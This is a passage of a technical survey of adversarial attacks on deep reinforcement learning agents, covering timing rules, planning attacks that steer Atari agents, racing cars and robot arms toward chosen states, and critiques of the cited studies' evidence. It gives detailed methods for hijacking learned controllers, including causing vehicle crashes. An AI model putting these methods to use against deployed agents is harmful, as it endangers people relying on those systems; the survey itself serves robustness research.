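$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla_s\,[\,Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2)\,]\rVert_1},$$

where $a_1$ is the preferred action and $a_2$ the target. For the same gradient, a gap of 6 takes three times the perturbation that a gap of 2 does. Networks may well be more sensitive at critical moments, in which case the difference would be smaller. The published results give the rewards under attack, and these combine two things: how well the adversary chose its moments and how often the perturbation worked.

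DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, with Pong as the exception. Huang and colleagues had also found DQN more susceptible, including in Pong. The two studies used different perturbation methods and size limits, so their disagreement over Pong is not surprising. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally plays Atari games better than DQN. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019), which used a trained adversary, gives the same order but small differences. For roughly the same loss of return, the adversary needed an average of 6.95 perturbations against DQN, 7.72 against PPO2 (an implementation of proximal policy optimisation, another policy-network method) and 8.71 against A2C, a close relative of A3C.

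### One pixel in six frames

The Atari attacks described so far read the victim's network directly and could alter the whole screen. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the adversary can only query the victim for its action probabilities, and it may change only a few pixels in a limited number of frames. In the extreme case, it changes one of the 84 × 84 pixels in a frame. The change to a pixel doesn't have to be small, so it can go from black to white.

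Without gradients, the adversary searches for the pixel's position and new value with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of ten candidates, recombines and mutates them, and repeats this for up to 400 queries. The search maximises

$$\max_{j\neq o}\ \pi(a_j\mid s_t+\delta_t)-\pi(a_o\mid s_t+\delta_t),$$

where $a_o$ is the action that the victim would have taken. As soon as the result is positive, some other action has overtaken $a_o$ and the search stops. Any other action will do, whereas the strategically-timed attack aims for the one the victim likes least. In Pong, a switch between two buttons that both move the paddle up would count as a success and do no harm.

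The timing rule uses the whole set of action probabilities. The adversary attacks if their normalised entropy,

$$\zeta_t=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\pi(a_i\mid s_t)\log\pi(a_i\mid s_t),$$

is below a threshold, where $m$ is the number of actions. Entropy is 1 when all actions are equally likely and near 0 when the victim is almost certain. The idea is the same as in the preference function, and with two actions both measures rank states identically. Duplicate actions distort this one as well. If the victim splits its probability evenly between two of Pong's six actions, the entropy is 0.39 even though it is certain about where to move the paddle.

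Qu and colleagues attacked agents trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a DQN agent's score fell from its usual 224 to 13.7 when the adversary changed one pixel per attacked frame, attacking on average six of about 535 frames. Attacking 27 frames greatly reduced a PPO2 agent's score. On Qbert, changing two pixels per attacked frame reduced a DQN agent's score from 10,000 to 0, but this attack used a looser threshold that allowed many more attacks.

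These numbers are much lower than 25%, but that doesn't mean the entropy rule is four or twenty times better than the preference function, because the perturbations are of a different kind and Breakout is unusually favourable to sparse attacks. The agent loses one of its five lives each time it misses the ball, so a few well-timed errors end the game.

On Space Invaders, an A2C agent scored higher than the DQN agent when neither was attacked, but its score fell faster as the number of altered pixels rose. The results therefore also do not support the idea that better players are harder to attack.

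### From a threshold to a number of attacks

Neither timing rule takes the attack limit $\Gamma$ as an input. The number of attacks depends on how many of the states the victim visits exceed the threshold. An adversary could estimate this number from unattacked episodes, but the attacks cause the victim to make mistakes, which lead it to different states.

In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, episodes also became shorter as the number of attacked frames rose, most clearly in Breakout, where fewer than 50 attacks shortened the game considerably. This makes the attack rate hard to interpret. Six attacks are about 1% of a 535-frame episode, but 4% of the frames played if they end the game after 150. A study that reports the rate should therefore also give the count and the episode length.

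The same threshold can also produce very different numbers of attacks on different victims. DQN agents in Pong and Seaquest seemed to withstand the entropy-based attack until the threshold was close to 1, because the adversary seldom attacked them. Qu and colleagues attributed this to the conversion from action values to probabilities, which left far fewer frames below any given threshold. That fits the softmax calculation, in which a gap of 0.2 produces two nearly equal probabilities. Researchers can avoid mistaking infrequent attacks for robustness by plotting reward against the attack rate, as Lin and colleagues did.

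To enforce a hard limit, the adversary can count its attacks and stop at $\Gamma$. It then attacks the first steps that pass the threshold, which may not be the best ones. The adversary may have attacks left at the end of the episode if the threshold is high, or run out before the most important moment if it is low.

### Whether strong preference means high stakes

The preference rule assumes that the victim is sure of itself when a mistake would be expensive. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this against a direct measurement. They define the true criticality of a step as the expected loss of discounted return when random actions replace the victim's own for $n$ steps from then on:

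$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R],$$

where $\pi'(t,n)$ acts at random from step $t$ to step $t+n-1$ and otherwise follows $\pi$. To estimate it, they save the state of the simulator, play on from there many times with different random actions, and average the losses. This is too slow to do while the agent is running, so they use the preference function of Lin and colleagues as a quick substitute and work out how the two are related.

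The relationship is loose. Grushin and colleagues warn that a preference measure can be low in a critical situation and high in a harmless one, and that a difference in probabilities does not indicate how severe the consequences would be. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier short paper on the same method, describes the relationship as often noisy. It was still strong enough for Grushin and colleagues to derive a useful safety margin for each step from the preference function. The margin is the number of random actions the agent can tolerate before its loss is likely to exceed a set amount. For an A3C agent in the shooting game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses fell within the lowest 5% of margins, compared with about 5% if the margins carried no information.

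Random actions are a milder test than an adversary that picks the worst action, and some will match what the victim would have done anyway. However, the definition covers several mistakes in a row, which a single action-value gap does not capture.

Grushin and colleagues also identify a weakness in the usual way of judging timing rules, which is to attack the steps with the highest scores and measure how far the return falls. This test exposes a rule that picks harmless steps, because the return stays high, but it can't reveal that a rule has missed a critical step. The Atari experiments have this weakness. They show that attacking a quarter of the steps was enough, but not whether attacking a better-chosen tenth could have been enough.

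*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) offers more favourable evidence. It claims to prove that attacking a frame with a larger variance of action values lowers the expected return at least as much as attacking one with a smaller variance. This cannot hold in general for an adversary who can force the worst action. If five of ten actions have a value of 10 and the other five have a value of 0, the variance is 25 and forcing the worst action lowers the return by 10. If nine actions have a value of 12 and one has a value of 0, the variance is only about 13, but forcing the worst action lowers the return by 12.

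Pan and colleagues experimented on a DQN driver in the TORCS racing simulator, which collected a reward of 571 over 500 frames when it was not attacked. They computed a single perturbation from the 20% of the first 60 frames with the largest variance and applied it to all later frames, which reduced the reward to 30. When they used the 20% with the smallest variance instead, the reward was 303. They read these results as confirmation of their claim. But the adversary attacked every later frame in both cases, so the experiment compares which frames are better for computing a perturbation and provides little evidence about when to apply one.

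### Beyond the every-step benchmark

The 25% result takes the effect of attacking at every step as its target, but an adversary can sometimes do more damage than that. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a small grid world. The victim has to cross one particular square by moving right to reach a reward of +1. The path to the worst outcome, a reward of −1, crosses the same square with the same move. An adversary that forces a different move at every step therefore keeps the victim away from the −1 square, and would do more damage by not attacking at the shared square.

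Choosing which steps to attack removes this problem but not the larger one. In a second grid world, an adversary using a timed attack can choose at each square between the victim's own move and the one wrong move that its perturbation method produces. If neither leads towards the −1 square, no timing will bring the victim there. Qiaoben and colleagues class the strategically-timed attack as untargeted, an awkward fit because it aims for a particular action. Their argument still applies, because this attack also has only one wrong action available in each state. In their view, timing rules reduce how often the adversary attacks without making it more capable.

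Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on learning agents, describe the reduction in attacked steps as the main development after the attack by Huang and colleagues. Later attacks were still timed for good moments, but they chose the steps and the wrong actions on a different basis. The critical point and antagonist attacks, for example, do not rely on the victim's preferences to pick their moments. Qiaoben and colleagues train a separate policy to collect as little reward as possible, then perturb the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy. The 2017 paper on the timing rule already included a second method, the enchanting attack, which plans a sequence of actions towards a state chosen in advance.

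## Steering the agent to a chosen state or goal

The enchanting attack by Lin and colleagues aims to bring the victim to one particular state, without considering the victim's reward. It uses many interventions, unlike the strategically-timed attack. Given a target state $s_g$ and a number of steps $H$, the adversary perturbs the victim's observations along the way so that the victim is at the target after $H$ steps. For example, the target could be a collision between a self-driving car and a certain obstacle.

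### Planning a route to the target

The adversary first plans a sequence of actions that leads to the target, as if it could choose the victim's actions directly. It then uses the Carlini-Wagner method to make the victim take the first action in that sequence.

To find out where a sequence leads, Lin and colleagues train a video-prediction network $M$. It takes the current screen and a series of actions and forecasts the screen $H$ steps later:

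$$s^{M}_{t+H}=M(s_t,A_{t:t+H}).$$

A plan is good if the Euclidean distance between this forecast and the target screen is small. The network models the game and uses no information about the victim, so the adversary needs white-box access to the victim only to compute the perturbation.

With six joystick actions, there are about $10^{31}$ possible sequences of 40 steps. The adversary therefore searches by sampling, with the cross-entropy method:

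1. It draws 2,000 action sequences at random.
2. It predicts the final screen for each and ranks the sequences by their distance from the target.
3. It keeps the best 400 and refits the sampling probabilities to them, so that actions common among the best sequences become more likely.
4. It repeats this for five rounds and adopts the sequence whose predicted final screen is closest to the target.

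This takes 10,000 forecasts for every action of the victim.

### When a perturbation fails

After the victim acts, the adversary discards the rest of its plan and makes a new one from the state the game has reached. Lin and colleagues do this because the previous perturbation may have failed. For example, if the plan for Ms. Pacman is left, left, up, but the victim goes right at the first step, the remaining actions start from the wrong place, and "up" may lead into a wall. A new plan can begin by going back to the left.

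Even if each perturbation works 95% of the time, all 40 actions of a fixed plan succeed in only 13% of episodes. Replanning also limits the effect of forecasting errors, because each new plan starts from a real screen.

Replanning does not help when the same failure recurs. The planner assumes the attacker can make the victim take any action, and a failed perturbation does not change that assumption. If no small perturbation makes the victim turn left in some corridor, the next plan may still include that turn. Replanning also cannot undo a permanent mistake, such as a lost life.

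### The test with random targets

To generate each target state, Lin and colleagues let the victim play until step $t$, saved the game, and applied $H$ random actions. The resulting screen became the target, so at least one sequence of actions led there. They then restored the saved game and ran the attack. A trial succeeded if the distance between the final screen and the target, normalised by the image resolution, was within a tolerance of 1. They used ten starting points, from the beginning of the game to 90% of the average episode length, and nine values of $H$ from 1 to 120.

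In Ms. Pacman, Pong and Qbert, the adversary reached targets up to about 40 steps away in more than 70% of trials. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the forecasts were less accurate. It may also have done worse because the target screen includes the enemies. If they move differently after the restart, even perfect control of the victim will not reproduce that screen.

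The 70% figure lacks a control because Lin and colleagues do not report how often an unattacked victim would end up within the tolerance. In Pong, random moves up and down largely cancel out and the ball covers only a few pixels, so a target 20 steps away may look much like the starting screen. Random targets are also rarely dangerous, so the test measures how well the adversary controls the victim but not whether it could cause a collision.

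### Training a network to impose another reward

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, give the adversary its own reward $r^A$ instead of a target state. In their example, a self-driving vehicle is meant to take goods from a seaport to a sorting centre, but the adversary makes it deliver them to the adversary's property.

The adversary does all its planning in advance by training a perturbation network $g_\theta$ to alter the input of a fixed DQN victim. The network takes the victim's four 84 × 84 pixel screens and outputs a change for every pixel, using layers that preserve the image's height and width. A clipping layer then shrinks the change if its Euclidean length exceeds $p=84\cdot84\cdot4\cdot\varepsilon$, and another layer keeps the altered pixels between 0 and 1. The main experiment uses $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, so $p$ is about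 2.8. A change of that length, spread evenly, alters each pixel by about 0.017, more than twice the limit of 0.007 in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. Tretschk and colleagues describe the changes as visible but too slight to disturb a human player.

The perturbation network and the victim together compute $Q_\phi(x+g_\theta(x),a)$. Tretschk and colleagues train this combination like an ordinary DQN that plays for $r^A$, but they adjust only $\theta$:

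$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(r^A_t+\gamma\max_a Q_\phi(s_{t+1}+g_{\theta'}(s_{t+1}),a)-Q_\phi(s_t+g_\theta(s_t),a_t)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta'$ is an older copy of $\theta$, used to make training more stable. The formula compares the value of an action with a better-informed estimate that includes the reward just received. Because the victim's parameters $\phi$ stay fixed, training can reduce the difference only by changing what the victim sees. If training succeeds, the victim's outputs for altered screens estimate the adversary's reward, and the victim pursues that reward by choosing the action with the highest value, as usual. Training also credits a perturbation for rewards that arrive many steps later, so this is a planning attack.

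### Results in Pong

Tretschk and colleagues tested the attack only in Pong. They trained five of the eight DQN victims themselves and took the other three from OpenAI's published models. The adversary received one point whenever the ball hit the middle 20% of the opponent's edge of the screen, whether or not the opponent was there to return it. Each victim played 40,000 frames from each of five random starts.

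Without an attack, the victims collected about 100 of these points by chance while trying to win. Under attack, they collected far more, about as many as agents that Tretschk and colleagues had trained from scratch for the centre of the edge. Tretschk and colleagues used those agents' scores to estimate what is achievable, so the victims' original training seems to have hindered the attack very little.

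For comparison, a simpler adversary uses one network to pick the best action for the adversary's reward and the fast gradient sign method to push the victim towards that action. On the five victims that Tretschk and colleagues had trained, these perturbations produced the desired action 86% to 95% of the time, and the simpler adversary did about as well as the perturbation network. On OpenAI's victims, the rate was only 49% to 61%, and the simpler adversary collected far fewer points.

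The simpler adversary chooses each action from the current state, so it recovers from occasional failures, as the enchanting attack does. But its action-picking network learned to play with full control of the paddle, which it did not have on OpenAI's victims. The perturbation network trained with the victim in place, so it could learn which actions it was able to cause and plan without relying on the others. Tretschk and colleagues also suggest this joint training as a possible explanation.

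### Planning online and training in advance

| | Enchanting attack | Perturbation network |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One screen, after $H$ steps | As much adversarial reward as possible |
| Preparation | Train a model of the game | Train the network with the victim in the game |
| Work at each step | 10,000 forecasts and a search for a perturbation | One pass through the network |
| If the aim changes | Plan for the new target | Train again |
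| If the victim changes | Keep the game model | Train again |

Tretschk and colleagues consider a reward more flexible than a target state, because a reward can encode a target state by giving the adversary a point on arrival, while no single screen represents hitting the centre repeatedly. However, a reward for reaching one exact state is hard to learn from, because an untrained adversary almost never receives it. The enchanting attack measures the distance to the target, so it has some guidance from the start.

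An adversary can also be trained in advance to steer the agent to a target state. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that brings a fixed victim to an adversarial goal. The adversary alters the victim's actions, not its observations, and needs a working copy of the victim and the environment to train on.

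### Why lost reward is the wrong measure

On the five-step road, an adversary that wants the vehicle on the side road needs one attack and causes damage of 6. If the adversary continued until the vehicle crashed, the damage would rise to 26, but it would lose the vehicle it wanted to divert. In Pong, a victim that missed every ball would do as badly as possible but would almost never hit the centre of the opponent's edge.

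Steering an agent can even increase its reward. Wu and colleagues describe a Space Invaders experiment in which an adversary forced a DQN to follow another policy. The DQN's score rose to near the average score of Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. Measured by lost reward, the attack failed, even though the adversary controlled the DQN.

Minimising the victim's reward is a special case of steering in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) tested robot arms that had trained against reward-minimising adversaries and found that most were still easy to steer towards other goals. An adversary rewarded for making the arm close a window instead of opening it scored 4,505 points with an undefended arm and 4,270 with a defended one. When the task was closing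 a tap, the defended arm was easier to steer than the undefended one.

### Choosing a behaviour by preference or example

An adversary may want the victim to follow a whole course of behaviour that is hard to write down as a reward. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An adversary that minimises the robot's reward keeps it away from the coins, but has no reason to drive it into the bomb. In the RAT attack, a judge compares pairs of short action sequences, and the adversary infers the behaviour the judge wants from these preferences. The adversary trains an "intention policy" to behave that way, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim acts like the intention policy.

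The method was tested on simulated robot arms from Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks, with the goal of making each arm do the opposite of what it had learned. The success rate ranged from 77.5% to 99% across the eight tasks. A programmed judge supplied 1,000 to 7,000 error-free comparisons per task, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with human judges, who make mistakes. Without the intention policy, the success rate on one tap task fell from 84.4% to zero.

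Yamabe and colleagues use demonstrations instead of comparisons. In their Behavior Imitation Attack, the adversary receives 20 recorded episodes of the target behaviour. A discriminator network learns to distinguish these from the victim's behaviour under attack, and the adversary earns more reward when the two are harder to tell apart. The adversary needs no gradients from the victim, which it treats as part of the environment. One version of the attack uses the victim's actions, and another uses only the sequence of states. Reducing the demonstrations to four episodes made little difference.

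They also attacked Meta-World arms, and each perturbation could change a sensor reading by at most 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives the average reward for the adversary's task, which is the opposite of the one the arm had learned:

| Adversary's task | Random noise | Step-by-step attack | Imitation attack | Agent trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 947 | 1,666 | 3,962 | 4,543 |
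| Pull handle | 1,426 | 2,198 | 4,268 | 4,442 |
| Unlock door | 391 | 531 | 3,336 | 4,690 |
| Lock door | 589 | 640 | 2,043 | 3,845 |
| Open window | 322 | 515 | 566 | 4,508 |

The step-by-step attack uses projected gradient descent to bring each of the victim's actions as close as possible to that of a policy trained for the adversary's task. It did worse than the imitation attack on all ten tasks in the study, even though the imitation attack has neither that policy nor full access to the victim. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the step-by-step attack optimising each step without regard to later decisions. They also found that in many states it never got close to the desired action, so some of the gap may come from a poor search for perturbations.

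No method did well at making the victim open the window, open the drawer or lock the door. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that these behaviours are too far from what the victim normally does. Bai and colleagues had high success rates on similar tasks, but the results are hard to compare because they attacked arms trained with a different algorithm and counted successes instead of reward.

To defend against these attacks, Yamabe and colleagues train the victim to change its actions less when its observations change, with most weight on the early steps of an episode. The defender does not need to guess the adversary's aim. On average, these victims earned 28.2% more on their original tasks than victims trained with equal weight on all steps, but two of the ten tasks account for much of that average, and the median gain is about 13%. The defence failed completely on one task, closing the drawer,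 where equal weighting had stopped the attack but roughly halved the victim's reward on its original task.

### Robots and planners in 2026

Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that trained adversaries are less effective when the victim sees images, and that attempts to overcome this limitation require white-box access. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, have that access and let a person do the planning. They compute in advance four image patches that push a robot forward, backward, left or right. An operator then watches the robot and switches between the patches in its camera stream. The victims learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, but like reinforcement-learning agents that see images, they turn those images into actions with a fixed neural network.

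The operators reached their chosen targets in every setting, including one with a real wheeled robot. In simulated indoor navigation, the patches had the intended effect only 66% to 70% of the time, but the operator could correct a wrong move with the next patch, so failures did not accumulate. Similarly unreliable perturbations were not enough in Pong, where a single wrong move can lose the ball. The patches are not subtle, since they cover a quarter of the image and change pixel values by up to a quarter of their range.

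Some newer robots plan their actions with a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions much as the enchanting attack's video model does. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attack such a robot by altering its camera image so that the model encodes it like an image of another state. The robot then plans for that state instead of its real one. The adversary can therefore induce the actions it wants by choosing a false state in which they would be best. Rathbun and colleagues prove that better prediction cannot fix this when the encoder confuses states that require different predictions, so the encoder must be robust.

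An adversary can also falsify the goal. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked a planner that receives a picture of where it should push a block. They changed each pixel in the picture by at most 4/255, and in successful attacks the planner pushed the block to a place the adversary chose. Random noise of twice the size had no harmful effect over 300 episodes. The adversary alters only one image, but the planner relies on it for the whole episode, so the number of altered images is a poor measure of how much of the robot's behaviour the adversary controls.

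## Choosing a few steps by their later consequences

The adversary plans ahead in the enchanting attack but perturbs observations all along the victim's route, whereas in the strategically-timed attack it perturbs fewer observations but judges each step on its own. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aim to combine foresight with few attacks. Like Lin and colleagues, they try to minimise the victim's return with a limited number of attacks, and they offer two ways to choose which steps to attack. In the critical point attack, the adversary forecasts where each possible mistake would lead. In the antagonist attack, a second agent learns by trial and error which steps are worth attacking.

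### The critical point attack

The adversary first records the victim's environment and trains a prediction model, a network that takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. It can feed each prediction back into the model and use the victim's own policy to work out what the victim would do next, so it can forecast several steps ahead. It also needs a danger measure $T(s)$, a number that describes how bad a state is for the victim. At each step $t$, the adversary then does the following:

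1. It forecasts the state $s_{t+M}$ that the victim will reach in $M$ steps if left alone.
2. It lists the possible sequences of $N$ wrong actions, starting now, where $N$ is at most $M$.
3. For each sequence, it forecasts the state $s'_{t+M}$, assuming that the victim acts normally again after the $N$ wrong actions.
4. It calculates how much the sequence changes the danger, $\lvert T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})\rvert$.
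5. If the change exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, it causes those $N$ actions. Otherwise it leaves the victim alone and starts again at the next step.

In the prose description, the adversary picks the most damaging sequence. In the pseudocode, it takes the first one that exceeds $\Delta$.

Because the adversary evaluates whole sequences, it can find mistakes that do damage only in combination. On the five-step road, an adversary with $N=M=4$ and a danger measure that registers crashes would find the crash when it reached step 2, even though the wrong actions at steps 3 and 4 have an action-value gap of zero. However, it considers only attacks on consecutive steps, so it would miss a pair of attacks that work together but lie ten steps apart. Longer sequences also take more computation, because six joystick moves give 36 sequences of two actions but 7,776 of five.

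The adversary compares all the mistakes it could cause at the current step, but it attacks as soon as a step passes the threshold, even if a much better opportunity is coming. $N$ is only the length of one burst of attacks, and the adversary may start another burst whenever a later step passes the threshold.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an adversary that compares possible moments to attack a team of agents. The adversary makes a fixed number of initial attacks per episode, each followed by attacks on other members of the team. It scores each starting step by the total fall in action values over the whole attack. Measuring that fall directly would require simulating an attack from every step, so a Transformer, a network designed for sequences, predicts it for a window of 20 steps. The adversary is most likely to start where the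 predicted fall is largest.

### One steering error in TORCS

Sun and colleagues' clearest example is a car in the TORCS racing simulator. Its agent controls the steering angle, on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, and earns

$$r_t=v_t\cos\alpha_t-v_t d_t ,$$

where $v_t$ is the speed, $\alpha_t$ the angle between the car and the direction of the road, and $d_t$ the distance from the centre line. The danger measure is simply $d_t$. One wrong steering angle can be enough to cause a crash, so $N=1$, but the effect takes a couple of steps to appear, so $M=3$.

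At each step, the adversary tries 200 steering angles, spaced 0.01 apart, in the prediction model. That takes 600 predictions, plus three for the undisturbed car. Searching for two wrong angles in a row would have meant trying 40,000 combinations at every step. In one example, no angle at step 36 would take the car far enough from the centre line, so the adversary waits. At step 64, it finds an angle that would put the car in danger by step 67 and attacks.

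To test the forecasts, Sun and colleagues marked which combinations of step and steering angle should be dangerous in a single drive, then carried out the same attacks in the simulator. The forecasts identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many of the attacks caused a crash. If 80% were harmless, always predicting "harmless" would be almost as accurate. The two kinds of error also have different consequences, since a false alarm wastes an attack, while a missed opportunity matters little if another follows soon.

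Sun and colleagues ran the attack with different thresholds for 2,000 episodes. A single attack did the most damage with $\Delta$ at about 0.82, and usually made the car crash or go out of control. TORCS normally scales the distance so that 0 is the centre line and 1 the edge of the track, so the adversary was waiting for a mistake that would carry the car most of the way to the edge. With a lower threshold, it can waste its attack on an error from which the car recovers, while a higher threshold is seldom met.

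The attack depends on someone who knows the task well enough to define danger. Sun and colleagues tried using the victim's reward as the measure, but forecasts of reward became inaccurate as the number of predicted steps grew. For the Atari games Pong and Breakout, they instead measured danger as the distance between ball and paddle multiplied by the probability that the ball was heading for the victim's side. The model, trained on about 20 million frames, predicted the contents of the game's memory because the screen image does not directly give the ball's position.

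In both Pong and Breakout, it took two wrong moves to make the paddle miss the ball. The exact threshold mattered little, since any value from 9 to 56 worked in Pong and any from 23 to 43 worked in Breakout.

### Attacks per point, per life and per episode

Sun and colleagues compare these counts with the 25% of steps that the strategically-timed attack needed in the original study, and describe that figure as applying to the same tasks. But it is an average over five Atari games, and of Sun and colleagues' three tasks, only Pong was among them. Their own runs of the strategically-timed attack provide a better comparison:

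| Task | Critical point | Antagonist | Strategically-timed | Attack rate of the strategically-timed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9.0% |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.5% |
| TORCS | 1 | not tested | about 80 | 20% |

The strategically-timed attack therefore did much better here than one would expect from the 25% figure. In the two Atari games, the critical point attack needed between a third and two fifths as many steps as the strategically-timed attack.

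The Atari counts cover only part of a game. If six steps are 9.0% of the total in Pong, the total is about 67 steps, and the same calculation gives about 111 for Breakout. A full match of Pong is much longer, since Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame used about 125 perturbations per episode, which implies around 1,250 frames. Sun and colleagues say that the antagonist attack needs three steps "in one life cycle", which presumably means one point in Pong and one life in Breakout.

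Over the 21 points of a lost match, the critical point attack would need about 42 attacks and the strategically-timed attack about 126. Sun and colleagues criticise Kos and Song's value-based timing for needing about 120 attacks, but that number is for a whole episode. On that basis, the critical point attack would still need fewer attacks, by a factor of about three instead of sixty.

In Breakout, two attacks for each of the five lives make ten per game. The entropy-based attack by Qu and colleagues needed only about six to ruin a DQN agent's score, and it used no forecasting. This makes it doubtful that a very sparse attack on Breakout needs foresight, but it doesn't show that the entropy rule is better, because the victims and the perturbations were different.

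The TORCS counts are for a 400-step episode, and both attacks faced the same kind of victim, an A3C agent that chose among seven steering positions. Even here, the 80 steps may be an overestimate, because Sun and colleagues equate them with 20% of a full episode, but a crash ends the episode early. If the car crashed at step 150, a 20% attack rate would mean 30 attacks, which is still far more than one.

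### Straight road and corners

The difference is so large in TORCS because the two rules lead to attacks in different places. In one drive that Sun and colleagues examined, the danger measure was high near a corner, from steps 105 to 135. The preference function, which measures how strongly the victim favours its best action over its worst, was high on a straight stretch, from steps 65 to 95.

Sun and colleagues explain that the car can get more reward on the straight, so the victim strongly prefers to keep going. But a mistake there does little damage, however strong the preference. A car pointing 10 degrees away from the direction of the road keeps more than 98% of the speed part of its reward for that step, and the victim has plenty of road to correct its course after one wrong movement of the wheel.

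Near a corner, the car is less stable and has less room, so the same error can take it to the edge within three steps. In a bend, the victim may also rate several steering positions almost equally and spread its probabilities across them. The preference function would then be low where a well-chosen error does the most harm, which is the mismatch that Grushin and colleagues warn about.

In Pong and Breakout, the two measures rose and fell at similar times, so better timing probably explains less of the improvement in these games. The critical point attack also chooses the wrong action by forecasting its consequences, whereas the strategically-timed attack always aims for the action that the victim ranks lowest. Sun and colleagues did not test one attack's timing with the other's choice of action, so their results do not separate the two effects. The critical point attack also starts with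 extra information, namely that distance from the centre line matters.

### The antagonist attack

The antagonist attack uses a reinforcement-learning agent, the antagonist, and needs neither a prediction model nor a danger measure. The antagonist receives the victim's state and outputs a number $p_t$ and an action $a'_t$. If $p_t$ is above 0.5 and the adversary has made fewer than $N$ attacks in the episode, the adversary uses the Carlini-Wagner method to perturb the observation so that the victim takes $a'_t$. Otherwise the victim acts normally.

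The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, $r^{\mathrm{adv}}_t=-r_t$, and it learns to maximise the discounted sum of this reward over the episode. It therefore learns from the victim's much later losses of reward, including those that depend on further attacks, as the perturbation network of Tretschk and colleagues does. But unlike that network, it can make only a few attacks and has to learn when to use them.

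Sun and colleagues trained separate antagonists for limits of one to five attacks. In addition to the Atari games, they tested them on four MuJoCo tasks, training each for eight million frames:

| MuJoCo task | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1 |
| InvertedPendulum, a pole balanced on a cart | 2 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | 3 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 5 |

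The table gives the number of attacks that reduced the reward "significantly". Sun and colleagues do not define a common level of damage, so the table cannot show that HalfCheetah is five times as robust as Hopper. The rules of the tasks probably matter too. In the usual versions of the first three tasks, the episode ends when the robot or the pole falls over, so one good attack can take away all later rewards. In HalfCheetah, the episode continues after a fall, and the robot can start running again.

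Sun and colleagues believe that the antagonist needs three attacks in Pong and Breakout because it has to explore without any knowledge of the game. The critical point attack needs only two in both games. An antagonist limited to two attacks could in principle cause the same mistakes, so it evidently failed to find them in training.

All these counts also depend on the victim taking the action the adversary wants. Sun and colleagues state that the Carlini-Wagner method works on every input, but they give no limit on the size of the perturbations. Without such a limit, an adversary can force almost any action, so the results show how many wrong actions are enough to ruin an episode, not how many small perturbations are enough.

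### An antagonist that does not know how many attacks are left

Sun and colleagues' training procedure counts the attacks and blocks any beyond the limit, but the antagonist's policy receives only the state $s_t$, not the count. The recursion for the five-step road showed that the best action can depend on the number of attacks left, so a policy that lacks the count can choose worse actions.

An antagonist trained for a single attack limit does not need the number of attacks left as an input if nothing in the task is random and every perturbation works. It can then follow one fixed plan, and the state alone is enough to identify its place in that plan. Leaving out the number becomes a problem when the antagonist can reach the same state with different numbers of attacks left. This can happen if the game contains chance, and it happens during training even without chance, because the antagonist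 tries different actions.

Suppose an antagonist on the five-step road has a limit of four attacks and, while still learning, attacks at step 1 in a fraction $q$ of its episodes. At step 2, it has three attacks left in those episodes and four in the others, but it sees the same state. With three left, turning the vehicle off leads to a return of 2 for the remaining steps, and keeping it on the main road leads to −1. With four left, the returns are −18 and −3. On average, the victim's return is therefore

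$$2q-18(1-q)\ \text{ after turning off,}\qquad -q-3(1-q)\ \text{ on the main road.}$$

Turning off the main road is the better choice for the antagonist only if $q$ is below 5/6. If it attacks at step 1 more often than that, it will learn to keep the vehicle on the main road. Attacking at step 1 then doesn't hurt its results, so it has no incentive to stop, and it never learns to cause the crash. An antagonist that could observe how many attacks it had left would turn off whenever it had four, and would soon learn that these episodes end much better for it.

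The block on further attacks causes another difficulty. After the antagonist has used its last attack, it still outputs $p_t$ and $a'_t$, and the procedure stores them as training data although they no longer have any effect. The same output in the same state can therefore cause a wrong action in one episode and do nothing in another, and the antagonist cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Causing collisions instead of lost reward

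The driving attack in *Less is More* (Fan and colleagues, 2024) addresses both difficulties. Its adversary also receives the number of attacks left, and each training episode ends with the last attack. Fan and colleagues describe the antagonist attack, which they mistakenly credit to Lin and colleagues, as an earlier attempt that neglects how rare the attacks are. They also mention a 2022 attack by Mo and colleagues that already cut training episodes short for this reason.

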